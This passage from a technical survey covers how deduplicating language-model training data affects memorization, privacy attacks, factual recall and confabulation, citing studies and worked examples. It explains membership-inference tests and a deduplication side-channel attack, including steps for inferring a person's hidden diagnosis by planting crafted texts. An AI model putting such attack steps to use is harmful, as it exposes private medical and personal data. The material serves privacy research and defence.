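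Differences in model size, training data and text length may explain why detection took fewer copies in Hubble, where 64 were enough for nearly perfect detection in the large model. The small Hubble model scored only 0.73 on book passages at 64 copies. OLMo-2's 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many as Hubble's, so several hundred copies in its corpus are about as frequent as 64 in Hubble's. The novel sentences were also only 10 to 16 words long, which gives a test less evidence than a 1,000-character passage. Both studies indicate that, for most texts with few copies, loss alone is weak evidence of whether a model trained on them.

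Deduplication can do little to protect texts that had few copies to begin with. *AttenMIA* (2026) describes a membership attack that uses a model's attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on others. The attack worked almost as well on the deduplicated Pythia models as on the originals. The paper attributes this to coarse deduplication, but the deduplicated models also trained for an extra half epoch, which may have contributed. If most of the tested texts had only one copy in each corpus, deduplication should make little difference to the attack.

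### When a similar text gives the same answer

A membership test can also flag a text that was never in the training data. An auditor normally sets the test's threshold by training some models with the text and some without it, then choosing a value that rarely flags the text when it is absent. This assumes that the training data without the text also contains nothing that closely resembles it.

*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* reports what happens when that assumption fails. The researchers took 200 news stories that exist in several versions and fine-tuned 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on different selections of text. They set the test's cutoff for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. When the exact story was absent but another version of it was present, the test wrongly classified 99.7 percent of the stories as members of the training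 set. This problem did not occur for stories without other versions.

If a share π of the absent texts have such relatives in the training data, the overall false-positive rate is

$$(1-\pi)\,P_{\text{none}}+\pi\,P_{\text{relative}}$$

where the two probabilities are the rates without and with a relative. With π at 10 percent, a test designed for 1 percent false positives would produce nearly 11 percent.

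The researchers then removed near-duplicates with MinHash at a Jaccard index of 0.8 and trained again. Versions below that cutoff stayed in the corpus. With a threshold set for 5 percent false positives, the test still wrongly flagged 92 percent of stories whose remaining versions had an index of 0.5 to 0.7, and 99 percent when the index was 0.7 to 0.8. When the versions were paraphrases with almost no shared wording, the rate fell to 10 percent. This agrees with Shilov and colleagues' finding that memorization depends mostly on wording.

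A positive result is therefore poor evidence that a developer used one particular page, but much better evidence that the developer used some version of it. When the exact story was absent, the models' scores could still be used to detect whether a relative of it was present, with a detection score of 0.98. If a filter deletes every exact copy of Ana's biography but leaves a lightly edited version, an attacker can still detect that her life story was in the corpus. Templates could also mislead, because two patients' records on the same form may share most of their wording, so a test on one patient's record might come out positive because of the other's. The study tested news stories, not medical forms, but the calculation above applies to both.

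### Answering questions about a person

The biographies that Wei and colleagues inserted describe fictional people, so the models could not have learned about them elsewhere. Each gives a nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, occupation, email address and ID number. To simulate attackers with different amounts of knowledge, the team prompted the models with different parts of a biography and asked for a missing detail. In some tests the model generated the detail, and in others the team checked which of 10 candidates (15 for email addresses) the model gave the highest probability.

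With the rest of the biography in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens got close to 100 percent of the details right after only 16 copies. The team also inserted the opening sentences of real judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, and the model completed the personal details in them about as accurately. An attacker might well have this much information. A former employer or someone with a redacted copy could know everything on a page except one line.

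Attackers who knew only a person's name did significantly worse, and how much worse depended on which personal detail they were after. The models could produce email addresses with every kind of prompt. They could complete an ID number when given all the text before it, but wrote a generic sentence when given only a name, so an audit that prompted with names alone would have missed the ID numbers. Some correct answers are not evidence of memorization, because even models that had never seen the biographies could often guess a nationality from a name.

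Information that a text only implies was harder to extract. The team added chat logs to the training data, written by people acting out short personal descriptions, but left out the descriptions. When asked to match a username to one of ten descriptions, the models did little better than guessing. When given a description and asked to pick the username, the large model was right up to 34 percent of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10 percent by chance.

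Another pair of models matches Ben's situation. Wei and colleagues had a language model rewrite each biography as many times as its assigned copy count, checked that every version kept all the details, and trained on these paraphrases instead of exact copies. When all but one detail was known, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy in choosing the right candidate fell only from 100 to 89 percent. When only the name was known, it was more accurate at high copy counts than the same-sized model trained on exact copies. The smaller model could pick some details from a list of candidates but could not generate them.

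Only one model of each size was trained on paraphrases, and the original biographies all followed one template, so the exact figures may not carry over to real pages. The direction of the result still matters for Ben, because a filter that compares wording leaves all ten of his pages in place, and a stranger who knows only his name may get more information about him from a large model than if the ten pages had been identical.

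### The size of the corpus and the order of training

On nearly all their tests, Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect in the 500-billion-token corpus than in the 100-billion-token one. They therefore recommend diluting sensitive text in more data, in addition to deduplicating.

Deduplication could therefore even increase the risk to Chloe slightly. Suppose it halves the corpus. If the developer still trains on the same number of tokens, the model trains on her page twice instead of once. If the developer trains on half as many tokens, her page makes up twice the share of the training data. Replacing the removed copies with new text avoids both problems. The effect is probably small, since a second exposure to a short text changed little in most experiments so far.

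Memorization also depends on when the texts appear in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, inserting the texts only during a particular half or quarter of training. For the models that received the texts in a single quarter, they tested versions saved every 2,000 steps on texts with 256 copies. Memorization rose while the insertions continued, peaked when they ended and then declined. As described in the earlier section on copy counts, memorization of texts inserted only in the first quarter was no longer measurable by the end of training.

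The team therefore also recommends training on sensitive text early, but a developer who knows which text is sensitive could often leave it out. Early training is more useful for whole sources that are valuable but contain some personal details, such as court records. Models may also forget less than they appear to. Duan and colleagues found sequences that models seemed to have forgotten but later reproduced without seeing them again.

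### How deduplication itself can leak

When a duplicate filter decides whether to keep one record, the decision can depend on another. If Chloe's medical form is nearly identical to a second patient's, the filter may delete the second patient's form because Chloe's is in the corpus. Anyone who can tell that the second form is missing then learns something about Chloe.

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses deduplication to find out whether a particular image is in the training data. The paper works mainly with image classifiers and assumes that the attacker can add a few items to the training data. The attacker adds a copy of the target image with a wrong label. If the target is already in the data and the filter deletes every copy of a duplicated image, the attacker's copy is deleted too. If the target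 is absent, the attacker's copy stays and the model learns the wrong label. The attacker then checks whether the model learned that label.

This attack identified 98 percent of the images that were in the data, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. Without deduplication, the best earlier attack of this kind caught 6.3 percent. Keeping one copy from each group of exact duplicates lowered the success rate to 41 percent, because the attacker's copy then survives half the time. But filters for near-duplicates allow a stronger version, which caught 90 percent. The attacker makes eight images that each resemble the target but not one another. If the target is in the data, it links all of them into one cluster and the filter keeps a single image; otherwise, all eight survive.

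Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a version for text. Suppose that the filter deletes every run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, and that the attacker knows all of Chloe's form except a one-word diagnosis. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker publishes 50 short texts that all open with one invented phrase and close with another, both specific to that diagnosis. Between the phrases, each text contains a different 50-token stretch of the form that includes the guessed diagnosis. If the guess is right, every stretch also occurs in Chloe's form, so the filter deletes it and leaves the two phrases side by side. The phrases stay separated if the guess is wrong. After training, the attacker joins each pair of phrases into a single string and checks which string has the lowest loss under the model. The right pair would have occurred side by side 50 times, close to the count at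 which the large Hubble model's loss revealed membership almost without error.

The attacker must know roughly how the filter works and publish the texts before the developer collects the data. Ordinary repetition can cause leaks without such effort, and Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that developers should keep deduplicating.

### Comparison with differential privacy

Deduplication comes with no guarantee for any particular person. Differential privacy does. It requires that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result of training. Formally, a training procedure A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

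$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much any one record can contribute to each update and adding random noise. The share of members that any membership attack catches can then be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 2, and ignoring δ, an attack with a 1 percent false-positive rate can catch at most 7.4 percent of members. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the limit is useful only at very low false-positive rates.

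The guarantee covers one record at a time, and in the fine-tuning experiments described below, a record is a sequence of 512 tokens. If Chloe's single page fits in one record, it gets the full guarantee, whereas deduplication cannot protect her. Ana's ten identical pages count as ten records, so the bound on the exponent grows from ε to 10ε. With ε = 2, the factor rises from 7.4 to about 485 million, which is too large to protect her. For this reason, Kandpal et al. and Debenedetti et al. both hold that differentially private training still needs deduplication. Ben has the same problem as Ana, but removing near-duplicates does not solve it for him because his address is in ten records that no near-duplicate filter will merge.

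Deduplicating a dataset before training with differential privacy can weaken the privacy guarantee. The guarantee covers the dataset left after deduplication, but one person's record can change which other records are removed. Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 near-duplicates of a target image to a dataset, deduplicated it and trained with differential privacy. Including or leaving out the target image then changed 256 training examples. For stated ε values of 1, 1.5 and 3, their attack showed that the true values for the whole process were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. A developer who wants a valid guarantee has to include the deduplication step in the calculation.

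The main obstacle to using differential privacy is that it makes models perform worse. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, using ε = 2. The developers detected no exact or approximate memorization. But *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model performs about as well on standard benchmarks as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

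Differential privacy can keep a model from learning facts as well as private details. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on more than 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that mostly did not exist when its original training data ended. They then had it write articles on those topics and used another model to check the claims. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. With differential privacy at ε = 16 the share was 33.8 percent, and at ε = 8 it was 31.6 percent, no better than before fine-tuning. In tests that controlled how often facts occurred, a fact had to recur several times before a model trained with differential privacy learned it. Under stricter privacy settings, the models did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested.

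Differential privacy therefore treats Chloe's birthplace and her home address alike, just as the training loss does. If the noise is strong enough to hide the address, the model probably won't learn the birthplace either. Ramesh and colleagues found that models trained with differential privacy often make false statements when they lack such facts.

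## Factual recall: copies of a text and mentions of a fact

Like differential privacy, deduplication may keep a model from learning facts that people want it to know. A model recalls a fact more reliably if its training data states the fact more often, and deduplication deletes some of those statements. It should therefore make models worse at recalling facts, especially rare ones, because the data contains the fewest statements of them.

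Both premises are only partly right. Recall of a fact rises with the number of mentions, but much of the evidence doesn't separate copies of a text from independent statements of the fact. Deduplication lowers the number of mentions, but the model may have learned little from the deleted statements, and the training time saved can go to other text. For pages built from templates, however, the danger is greater than the argument implies, because a filter can delete the only statement of a fact.

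### Recall and the number of mentions

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested whether models answer a question better when more of their training documents are relevant to it. For each trivia question in the TriviaQA dataset, they identified the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They then counted the documents in each model's training corpus that mention both entities.

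Accuracy rose with this count in every model tested. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of the questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with about 10,000. That is a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. If the trend continues below 10 documents, and if a copy counts as much as any other document, then cutting Ana's ten identical pages to one would lower the chance of a right answer about her by about 10 percentage points.

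A document that names both entities may not state the fact. The team read 300 of the documents they had counted. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant. Ten counted documents therefore amount to three or four mentions of the fact, plus any that the counting program missed.

To test whether questions about rare facts are harder for some reason other than rarity, the team compared the models with people answering Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions are not intrinsically confusing.

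In an experiment, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents each had, and picked 100 questions from each group. Then they deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30 percent of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and about as badly on questions that had few.

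This is strong evidence that the documents cause the recall. It is weaker evidence about deduplication, because Kandpal and colleagues deleted all the documents, while deduplication normally leaves one page from each cluster. Their counts also don't distinguish ten copies of one page from ten independent pages, so Ana and Ben would get the same count.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, come closer to isolating the effect of mentions. They generated biographies of invented people and varied how often each fact appeared in training. In their main dataset, a program chose and ordered the sentences anew for each exposure, so a thousand exposures would hardly ever repeat a biography word for word.

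They measured learning in bits. A birthplace drawn from 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, to specify. Birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer together take about 47. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and after 100 exposures about 1 bit. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the details of about 4.3 million people in the first case and 2.1 million in the second, ignoring the bits needed for their names. (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* puts a later estimate of capacity, by Morris and colleagues in 2025, at about 3.6 bits.)

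Cutting mentions tenfold thus halved what the models stored, a much smaller loss than a proportional one. Both exposure levels are well above that of a rare fact, and going from ten mentions to one could reduce storage by more or less than half.

The same pattern appears in real pretraining. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares how often facts occur in OLMo's training corpus with how reliably the model recalls them. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it correctly. The correlation appeared early in training and grew stronger.

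### Rare facts in current models

The scores for BLOOM and GPT-4 are now out of date. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3 percent of questions about the most popular entities and 19.0 percent of questions about the least popular. Better recall of rare facts seemed far off at the time. Kandpal and colleagues projected that a BLOOM model would need more than a quintillion parameters, millions of times its actual size, to match people on the rarer questions in the Natural Questions dataset.

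Newer models have done much better than that projection would suggest, although on different questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, separately, whether they could recall them. To test storage, they gave the model the original text up to the point where the answer appears, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text. Two followed the direction of the original sentence and two reversed it, for example by asking which band first played at a given club instead of where the band first played. To pass the recall test, the model had to answer each of the four correctly more than half the time.

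The team used page views as a stand-in for rarity. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of pages.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning first | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

So this model had stored nearly all the rare facts but had trouble retrieving them. It recovered many when allowed to write out some reasoning before answering, even though each question needed only one step. Small models had failed to store many of the facts. Gemma 3 failed to store 85 percent of them with 1 billion parameters and 23 percent with 27 billion.

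These results suggest that when a fact loses most of its mentions, a large model might still store it in its parameters but fail to produce it when asked a plain question. The storage test prompts the model with the original wording, so a model that had only memorized a page could pass the test and then fail all four questions.

Later models show a similar mix in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested them on rare facts with several verified answers. The three strongest models gave none of the verified answers for only 2 to 3 percent of the facts, but gave all of them for only about half. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all of them for 5.5 percent of the facts on average. Popularity also matters in longer writing. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's factual accuracy scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for popular subjects and from 0.50 to 0.63 for obscure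 ones.

None of these tests measures how many times the training data stated each fact, because the companies don't publish their data. Page views are only a proxy for that count. Even an obscure Wikipedia article probably appears on more mirror sites than Chloe's single page, so the 94.5 percent may not extend to facts like hers. Still, the link between rarity and poor recall has persisted across several generations of models, though it has weakened, especially for storage.

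### When a copy works as a mention

Even if recall depends on mentions, nine identical copies of Ana's page may not be nine useful mentions of her birthplace. In an earlier part of their *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that such copies can be almost useless.

Researchers wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained small models on them from scratch. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. In the basic version of the training data, each person had one biography. In other versions, each person had several biographies worded differently, or the sentences were shuffled.

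Models trained on one wording of each biography could reproduce it but mostly could not answer questions about it. Varying the wording fixed this, while making the model larger, training it longer or changing the fine-tuning did not. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an improvement from 9.7 to 96.6 percent of facts in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal activations. When the training biographies varied in wording, the classifiers could read nearly all the details at the position of the person's name. When each biography had a single wording, the information was spread over its other words. This makes sense given the training loss, because a model that always sees a biography in the same words can predict the employer from the text before it without tying the employer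 to the name. That doesn't help the model answer a question that gives the name without that text.

On this account, deduplicating Ana's page would do little harm to factual recall, because the extra copies mostly taught the model the page's wording. The Hubble biographies are consistent with this, since someone who knew only a name could get more information from a large model trained on many paraphrases than from one trained on the same number of exact copies.

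But two of Allen-Zhu and Li's other results suggest that a model can sometimes learn a usable fact from a single wording. When they mixed the questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about everyone else, each of whom still had only one biography. They also gave some people, called celebrities, varied biographies and left the rest with one. Accuracy rose for the people with one biography too. The web has many question-and-answer pages and many people described on multiple sites, so a model trained on it has probably learned to tie facts to names and can do so for Ana even from a single wording. If so, further copies of her page might help.

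Lee, Huang and colleagues compared copies with rewritten versions in models already trained on web text. They took 36 documents that OLMo 2 could not have seen: computer science papers, American court opinions and medical case reports. They then continued training the model, showing it the documents, or rewritten versions of them, 100 times. Some rewritten versions were paraphrases. Others, which the team calls auxiliary views, explained the same content as a blog post, a textbook chapter, or a set of questions and answers. Every condition used the same number of tokens on the documents' content.

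The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model in a run that imitated ordinary pretraining as closely as possible. The answer to a factual question is stated in a document, while inference questions require combining statements. The last column is the average log probability of the exact words missing from a factual sentence, and values closer to zero are better.

| What the model trained on | Factual questions right | Inference questions right | Log probability of exact words |
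|---|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

Here identical copies helped as much as paraphrases, which supports the worry about deduplication more than Allen-Zhu and Li's result does, but neither helped much. Repeating the originals added 2.9 points on factual questions, while explaining the content in other forms added 8. The model that saw only auxiliary views was the worst of the four trained models at predicting the documents' exact words but the best at answering questions about them.

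Another language model wrote the auxiliary views, and a related one wrote the test questions, so shared phrasing could have revealed the answers. The team checked for this and found that the target phrases appeared less often in the auxiliary views than in the originals or paraphrases.

They also suggest why earlier studies disagree. They found that paraphrases beat copies only when the batch size was small, meaning the model processed few texts before each update. Allen-Zhu and Li had found a very large benefit from rewording, which the team says conflicts with a study by Chang and colleagues (2024). Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts at intervals during pretraining. The model learned a little from each exposure, but what it had learned then faded. If the same is true of ordinary facts on the web, even an identical copy can be a useful reminder once the effect of the first exposure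 has faded.

A copy of a page seems to improve a model's recall of facts by anywhere from almost nothing to as much as a paraphrase would, depending on what else is in the corpus and how the developer trains the model. In both studies, the models were trained on each text many times. Neither study compares ten exposures with one, which is the change deduplication would make for Ana.

### Pages that differ only in their facts

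When a filter removes exact duplicates, at least one statement of every fact remains, because the page it keeps states everything the deleted pages stated. Removing near-duplicates can delete the only statement of a fact. This risk is greatest for pages made from a template, because the words that differ between them are often the facts.

Suppose software has written a 200-word encyclopedia article about each of a thousand small towns. Any two articles differ in four words spread through the text, such as the town's name, its river, its population and the year of its charter. They share 176 of their 216 distinct 5-grams, a Jaccard index of 0.81. A MinHash filter would match such a pair more than 99.9 percent of the time with Lee and colleagues' settings, and about 95 percent of the time with those in *The FineWeb Datasets*. The additional checks on true similarity would not prevent these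 matches, because the articles really are that similar. The filter would keep one article and delete up to 999, along with the population figures they contain. If no other page gives those figures, their mention counts fall from one to zero.

Deduplication cut the mentions of Ana's birthplace from ten to one, and a model might still learn it. But a model can't learn a population figure that is no longer in the corpus, however long it trains.

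Something like this happens in real corpora. Most of the duplicates that Lee and colleagues saw in Wikipedia were automatically generated pages, such as the results of sports games. Their procedure also matched the two award pages mentioned earlier, which differ in who won, the main thing a reader would want from either page.

Only about 11,000 Wikipedia pages had a near-duplicate, and the filter would keep some of them. Web text contains far more templates, but many of the facts in them are of little use to most people, such as how many flights a week an airline ran from Halifax to Basel in 2019.

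Removing repeated passages instead of whole documents causes a different problem. When near-identical documents differ in a few words, a filter for exact repeats cuts the text between those words if it is long enough, but leaves the words themselves. A population figure may then remain without the sentence that identified the population.

Some filters deliberately ignore details. Wang and colleagues replace dates, prices, page numbers and statistics with placeholders before comparing passages, so that different versions of one template match. They do this for ordinary prose but not for code, where changing a constant can change what a program does, though a number can matter as much in prose. If two passages gave different founding years for two museums in otherwise identical words, the filter would count them as copies, and a developer who kept only one would lose the other museum's founding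 year.

### The same training budget, spent on other text

The argument against deduplication counts statements in the corpus, but a model learns from the statements it actually meets in training. Suppose a developer trains on T tokens drawn at random from a corpus of N tokens. If the corpus states a fact m times, the model will meet it on average

$$e=\frac{mT}{N}$$

times. Deduplication lowers m for some facts, but it also lowers N. If T stays the same, the model meets a fact more often after deduplication whenever the fact has lost a smaller share of its mentions than the corpus has lost of its tokens.

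Wang and colleagues' experiments show how large this effect can be. They started from 6.28 trillion tokens of educational web pages, and removing near-duplicate documents left 1.01 trillion. They trained each model on 295 billion tokens, which is 4.7 percent of the original corpus or 29 percent of the deduplicated one. If the pages about Ana, Ben and Chloe had been in that corpus, a model would have met their birthplaces this many times on average:

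| | Before deduplication | After deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (ten identical pages) | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Ben (ten different pages) | 0.47 | 2.9 |
| Chloe (one page) | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Ana loses about 40 percent of her exposure instead of 90 percent, while Ben and Chloe each gain sixfold. A fact that appears on only one page loses exposure if that page has more than about six copies, and gains exposure if it has fewer. This reverses the original argument for rare facts as a group, because facts on a single unduplicated page are about the rarest there are.

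The benefit depends on how much of the corpus was duplicated. Near-duplicates made up only about 3 percent of C4, so removing them would hardly raise anyone's exposure, while Ana would lose almost nine tenths of hers. The benefit also depends on keeping T fixed. If a developer makes exactly one pass over the corpus whether or not it is deduplicated, deduplication saves computation but doesn't raise Ben's or Chloe's exposure.

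Some evidence suggests that a model learns more facts in total when it sees them at more even frequencies. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, show that when training data holds more facts than a model can store, the model falls short of its storage capacity, and that the shortfall is worse when a few facts are very frequent and many are rare. They used the training loss to select data with fewer facts and more even frequencies. With this selection, a 110-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text memorized 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did without it, matching a model ten times larger trained on all the data.

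Deduplication also evens out how often facts appear, though less precisely, since it doesn't remove a famous person's thousands of independent biographies. Ye and colleagues' method increases the total number of facts learned partly by giving up some facts so that the model can learn others. A higher total therefore doesn't guarantee that the model learns rare facts.

The text that replaces the deleted copies also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk text, using seven junk tokens for every useful one. The amount of useful knowledge the model could store fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each useful fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 with 1,000 exposures. Moderately rare facts are therefore the most vulnerable to junk text. Replacing copies of factual pages with low-quality text could harm recall of those facts in two ways, by reducing the model's exposure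 to them and by adding junk. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start, much as a web address marks a page's source, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

### Recall before and after deduplication

A direct test would be to train one model on a corpus with its duplicates left in and another on the deduplicated corpus, for the same number of tokens, then compare how well they recall facts, grouped by how often each fact is mentioned. Few published experiments come close to this design.

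The closest study is by Wang and colleagues, who trained 30-billion-parameter models on versions of the same corpus that had been deduplicated in different ways. They tested the models on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, among other benchmarks. The last three rows of the table show versions made from the corpus after near-duplicate documents had been removed.

| Training text | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
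|---|---|---|
| Not deduplicated further | 25.87% | 78.75% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 27.65% | 77.92% |
| Exact repeated passages also removed, within each part of the corpus | 28.67% | 78.06% |
| All but one copy of each repeated passage also removed | 24.32% | 77.36% |
| Extra copies of short or less frequent passages kept | 28.14% | 78.89% |

Removing five sixths of the corpus as near-duplicate documents raised the score on one of the two tests, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, by 1.8 points and lowered the other by 0.8. This is evidence against a large general loss of factual recall. Keeping only one copy of each repeated passage, the strictest treatment, gave the lowest score on both tests. Finding repeated passages by the same method but keeping extra copies of some gave scores 3.8 points higher on Natural Questions and 1.5 points higher on TriviaQA. This would be expected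 if some repeated paragraphs contained facts that the model needed to be trained on more than once.

But the team reports one score for each setting and no error bars, so differences of a point or two could come from chance. The questions are also a poor test for rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that TriviaQA often asks about things with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in a training corpus. Facts like these can lose many mentions and still have plenty left. A model could lose most of its facts about people like Ana and still get the same TriviaQA score.

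*How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) splits its results by rarity. Language models had extracted 2.5 billion tokens of structured notes from 167,034 patient histories. The researchers counted 79 percent of these tokens as redundant, mostly because the software had pasted a patient's history into every item it extracted, repeating each history about 43 times on average.

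The two researchers further trained a medical language model on either the raw or the deduplicated notes, using the same number of tokens each time. They then tested how well it identified disease names in medical texts, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed names and false finds. They had expected deduplication to help most with rare diseases, because the copying gave extra weight to long, complicated histories.

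| Change in score after deduplication | All diseases | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark (NCBI-Disease) | +0.029 | +0.026 | +0.012 |
| Second benchmark (BC5CDR-Disease) | +0.014 | +0.019 | −0.012 |

The overall gain held on both benchmarks and after shorter training. Rare diseases showed no reliable effect. The first benchmark contained only 152 mentions of them, and the 95 percent interval for the change ran from −0.028 to +0.041, so a moderate benefit or a moderate harm is still possible.

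The study supports the idea that replacing copies with fresh text makes better use of a fixed training budget. It cannot show what happens to rare facts, because the model only had to recognize a disease name in a sentence that contained it. A model can do that from the word's form and the words around it, without knowing anything about the disease. The effect of removing mentions of a fact would show up in a task such as recalling which gene causes the disease, with no text to consult.

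## Confabulation and facts stated only once

A model that lacks a fact can answer "I don't know" or make something up. Recall scores count both as failures, but only the made-up answer misleads the user. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often certain models make false statements. The limit rises with the share of facts that the training data states exactly once, and deduplication can reduce a fact's mentions from ten to one. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem in experiments and concluded that their results count against deduplicating everything, though the theorem supports that conclusion less than it seems to.

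### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

Suppose a corpus contains n statements, each drawn independently from the same source and each giving one fact. Facts that the source states often will probably appear several times, and many rare facts won't appear. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the source gives a fact that the corpus lacks. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this probability from the corpus alone, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n.

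This works because the next statement from the source is in almost the same position as one removed at random from the corpus. The removed statement's fact is missing from the rest of the corpus only if it was stated once. If 30,000 of 100,000 statements give facts stated only once, the chance of removing one of them is 30 percent. The next statement should also have about a 30 percent chance of giving a new fact.

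The algebra confirms this. If the source states fact y with probability p_y, the expected values are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{single-mention rate}]=\sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^{n-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}]=\sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^{n}$$

They differ only by one factor of 1 − p_y, and the difference is at most 1/n. Both formulas assume that the draws are independent.

### From missing facts to false statements

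Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes statements without a prompt. They call it calibrated if, for each group of statements to which it gives the same probability, the source's average probability equals the model's. Calibration in this sense concerns how often the model makes a statement, not how sure it is when it answers a question.

If the missing mass is 30 percent, a calibrated model must devote about 30 percent of its output to statements that were not in its training data. A model that only repeated facts from the corpus would give such statements a probability of zero, and its miscalibration would be 0.3. But the training data doesn't show which of the unseen statements are true. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model can vary the person, food, place or day endlessly, and almost all of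 the resulting sentences will be false.

Their simplest version of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$g(H)\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

g(H) is the share of the model's output that is false, MF with a hat is the single-mention rate, and Mis(g, p) is the miscalibration of the model g against the source p. The number of true statements is at most e^(−s) times the number of plausible false ones. The last term accounts for random variation in the sample.

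For example, if 30,000 of 100,000 statements appear only once, miscalibration is 0.05 and the confidence level is 95 percent (δ = 0.05), the sampling term is about 0.017. With a million plausible falsehoods for every truth, the sparsity term is only 0.00006, so the model must confabulate in at least 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.017, or about 23 percent, of its output. With a thousand falsehoods per truth, the sparsity term rises to 0.06 and the minimum falls to about 17 percent.

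The proof makes several assumptions:

- The documents are independent draws from a source that does not change.
- Each document gives at most one fact of the kind in question, and all of these facts are true.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

The last assumption restricts the bound to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. The bound does not cover sums, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic. Many real facts fall between these extremes. For example, a person's lunch is predictable if they eat the same one every day, and a model that learns such habits may confabulate less. Kalai and Vempala also prove a weaker version of the bound that allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others.

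An artificial model shows that no general proof could give a much higher minimum confabulation rate for calibrated models. This model memorizes every fact in the corpus. It draws a share of its output equal to the single-mention rate at random from unseen statements, and repeats known facts the rest of the time. It is very nearly calibrated, and its confabulation rate is no higher than the single-mention rate.

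A calibrated model can confabulate at a rate far above the missing mass. Under Kalai and Vempala's definition, a model that gives every statement, true or false, the same probability is calibrated, yet almost everything it writes is false. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must confabulate from the claim about how often, but it describes the rate as approximately equal to the missing mass, which calibration alone does not guarantee.

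Real models also confabulate more than the bound requires. The title of a published book or article usually appears in many places, so the single-mention rate for titles should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. Lowering the single-mention rate further would do little to reduce confabulation about facts like these.

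### Films and invented biographies

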